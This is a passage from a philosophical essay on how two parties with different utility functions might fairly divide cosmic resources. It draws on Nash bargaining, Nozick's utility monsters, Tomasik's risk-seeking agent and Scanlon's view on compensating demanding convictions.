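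A's larger share can include both resources that B can't use and resources that B would have used. If B can use only 1% of the cosmos, B couldn't have used any of the extra 49% that A receives beyond an even split, so B loses nothing. If B has square-root utility, A gains 17 percentage points of fulfilment compared with an even split and B loses 13. B then gives up resources that it values because the value of extra resources diminishes less for A than for B.

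In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described utility monsters, beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Under the utilitarian rule, everyone else would give up everything to them. A party that could fill each galaxy with a trillion happy lives looks like such a monster. Nash's rule gives B some protection, because the division doesn't depend on the scale of A's utility.

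An agent that values each additional unit of resources more than the last doesn't get a larger expected share from a linear opponent either. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size, and so prefers a 50% chance of all matter to a guaranteed half. If it bargains with a linear party under Nash's rule, they hold a lottery that gives each an even chance of getting everything.

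A might reject the comparison with a gourmet's taste for plovers' eggs, because a total utilitarian thinks that filling galaxies with good lives is right. Scanlon's discussion of religion suggests that this wouldn't entitle A to a larger share. He finds it odd to compensate people for a burdensome religion, since they follow it because they think it is true and don't regard it as bad luck. By the same reasoning, a fair division would give A the means to act on its convictions, but wouldn't add galaxies because those convictions are so demanding.

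A could answer that it is asking for the sake of the people who would live in those galaxies. If those possible people have a claim to exist, the dispute has more than two parties, and a rule based only on A's and B's preferences leaves most of them out. If they have no such claim, A can appeal only to its own convictions, and B's convictions deserve the same respect.
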